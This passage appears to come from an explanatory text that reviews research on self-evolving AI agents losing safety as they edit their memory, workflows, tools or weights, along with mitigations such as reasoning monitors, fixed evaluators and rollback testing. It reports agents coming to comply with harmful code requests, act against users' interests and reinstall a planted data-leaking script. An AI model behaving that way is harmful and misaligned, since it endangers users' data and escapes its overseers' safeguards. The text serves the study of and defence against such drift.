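Experiments with real agents have found a good deal of drift. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which an agent's parts do their work). The researchers compared each agent's safety before and after it tried to improve at ordinary tasks.

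| What the agent changed | What the researchers measured | Before, or without it | After, or with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, by saving strategies from three rounds of programming tasks | Requests for harmful code that it refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of improvement on programming tasks | Requests for harmful code that it refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Memory of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance | Responses that went against the interests of users or others | 0% | 71.8% |

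In the memory test on harmful code, the share of requests the agent successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It refused far fewer requests, but many of its attempts failed.

The third row comes from 40 cases in which Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand, so it shows how models respond to a misleading history, not how often they would acquire one. The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see whether an agent would acquire such a history. The agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety fell sharply.

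Changing the weights caused a more gradual decline in safety. Models that trained on programming tasks they had set themselves became less safe as training went on, even though the tasks were harmless. One agent that operated a computer avoided phishing websites at first but lost this caution after training itself.

Agents also wrote tools with security flaws and reused them where the flaws mattered. On average across eight models, 65.5% of these test cases ended unsafely, and the rate for the worst model was 76%. This is weaker evidence of drift, because a model can write insecure code on its first attempt. Saving the tool is still dangerous because it repeats the flaw in every later task that uses it.

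Memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories of safe tasks on websites or in simulated households, then gave them harmful tasks. All seven became more likely to comply. On one set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%, with their weights unchanged.

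Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts alone might explain the increase in compliance. With memory that kept growing during use, GPT-4o complied with 51% of the harmful browser tasks. With extra instructions of the same length instead of memories, it complied with 38%, about the same as with no memory. Their explanation is that memories of completed tasks describe how to get things done but never when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

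*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-editing personal assistant with an otherwise identical one that could not edit itself. The assistants worked for an invented user, with access to email, health and financial records, and received feedback on whether they had completed each task but not on whether they had done so safely. In the cases the paper reports most prominently, the self-editing assistants failed 43.9% of safety tests and the others failed none, but these cases came from an automatic search for ones where the self-editing assistants failed and the others did not.

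Counting every test that the search tried gives a fairer comparison. The self-editing assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). This gap may still overstate the difference, because the search kept revising tests to find ones that only the self-editing assistant would fail. In one failure, an assistant wrote itself a tool that removed private details only when asked, when it should have removed them by default.

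Attackers can exploit the same mechanism. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the leaking script again. The researchers mixed malicious tasks with related harmless ones, then gave the agent harmless tasks in a new session. The agent saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and in 15 the harm carried over to the new session. Because the experiment relied on malicious requests, it doesn't measure whether agents become unsafe without them.

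Self-editing can also make an agent less competent. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written skill files with no tasks or feedback to guide them. After 30 rounds, agents using the files scored 15 points lower on average on one benchmark. The models kept what they would have written anyway and dropped the expert's less obvious knowledge first. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loss when an agent repeatedly summarises its memory. For example, "Don't restart the database while passengers are checking in" might become "Don't restart the database", and the assistant would leave a broken database running all night.

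Most of this drift is a loss of caution or knowledge. The agents generalised from what had worked, and the results can be explained without assuming that they developed a goal of survival or power. The tests were simulations, many using models that are now old, so they don't show how often such failures occur in products.

### What could hold a system at one stage

Fixing the weights would stop the ferry company's assistant from reaching the sixth stage. The company would have to keep paying for a long instruction file and wait for its supplier to release better models. Consequence invariance, the rule in the Scientist AI design against training on the effects of a system's outputs, would also forbid the monthly training run.

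Fixed weights do not prevent drift. Zhao and colleagues found it even though all the agents they tested had fixed weights. Weights also stay fixed only if the assistant can't write to them. Blocking its access to training programs would not be enough, since the model that edited its own weights did so directly, without training.

Erasing the assistant's memory after every task would return it to the third stage. It would forget everything it had learned about the website and again lose 20 minutes every Monday. In the tests by Das and colleagues, the self-editing assistants completed 47% of later tasks and the unchanged ones 36%. The difference gives some idea of how much less an assistant would get done without its memory, though these tests too used specially selected cases.

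There is good evidence that complete erasure stops drift. But when Mao and colleagues deleted every conversation, file and running program between tasks and kept only the skill library, the harm still carried over. An assistant that maintains software can leave text for later sessions in many places, such as code comments. Erasure also does not make an agent safe in other respects, since the assistants that could not edit themselves still failed 24% of safety tests.

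The assistant could keep learning if the programmers approved each edit. But if it proposed 40 edits a week and each took 15 minutes to review, they would spend ten hours on them, nearly as much time as the confidence scores had saved. They would probably catch an instruction to send private files to a stranger, but they would be much less likely to catch the drift that Zhao and colleagues found, because each memory was harmless when read alone. The workflow that made an agent refuse fewer harmful requests also looked harmless. It made three attempts at each task and chose the best, which was sometimes the most complete piece of malicious code.

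Automatic checks cost less of the programmers' time, and researchers have tested several.

- Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and not as rules. Refusals of harmful code requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.
- Mao and colleagues checked skills both when an agent saved them and when it reused them. Harm in new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed less of its harmless work there. A gentler version preserved nearly all of that work and reduced the harm by 16 points.
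- Das and colleagues monitored the assistants' written reasoning. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from instructions or memory but only 55% of those that came from tools, where the reasoning can look fine while the tool contains the flaw.

Developers can also let the assistant propose changes without letting it alter the standard for accepting them. Liu (2026) did this in *Reglos* with a personal agent that rewrites its own scaffold. A second model from a different family screens each change for attempts to game the benchmark, and a fixed evaluator later determines which changes to accept. The agent outperformed other leading memory systems, so a fixed standard need not prevent useful improvement. But the evaluator can miss problems it doesn't measure, so an agent can get better at remembering a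 user's preferences while becoming less careful with the user's data.

The ferry company could reduce that risk by running its full set of safety tests on the whole assistant after each batch of edits, and restoring the previous version if the results got worse. This would catch harmless-looking notes that add up to a harmful habit, if the tests covered that habit. The assistant would have to wait for the results before using anything it had learned, and someone other than the assistant would have to keep the tests up to date.
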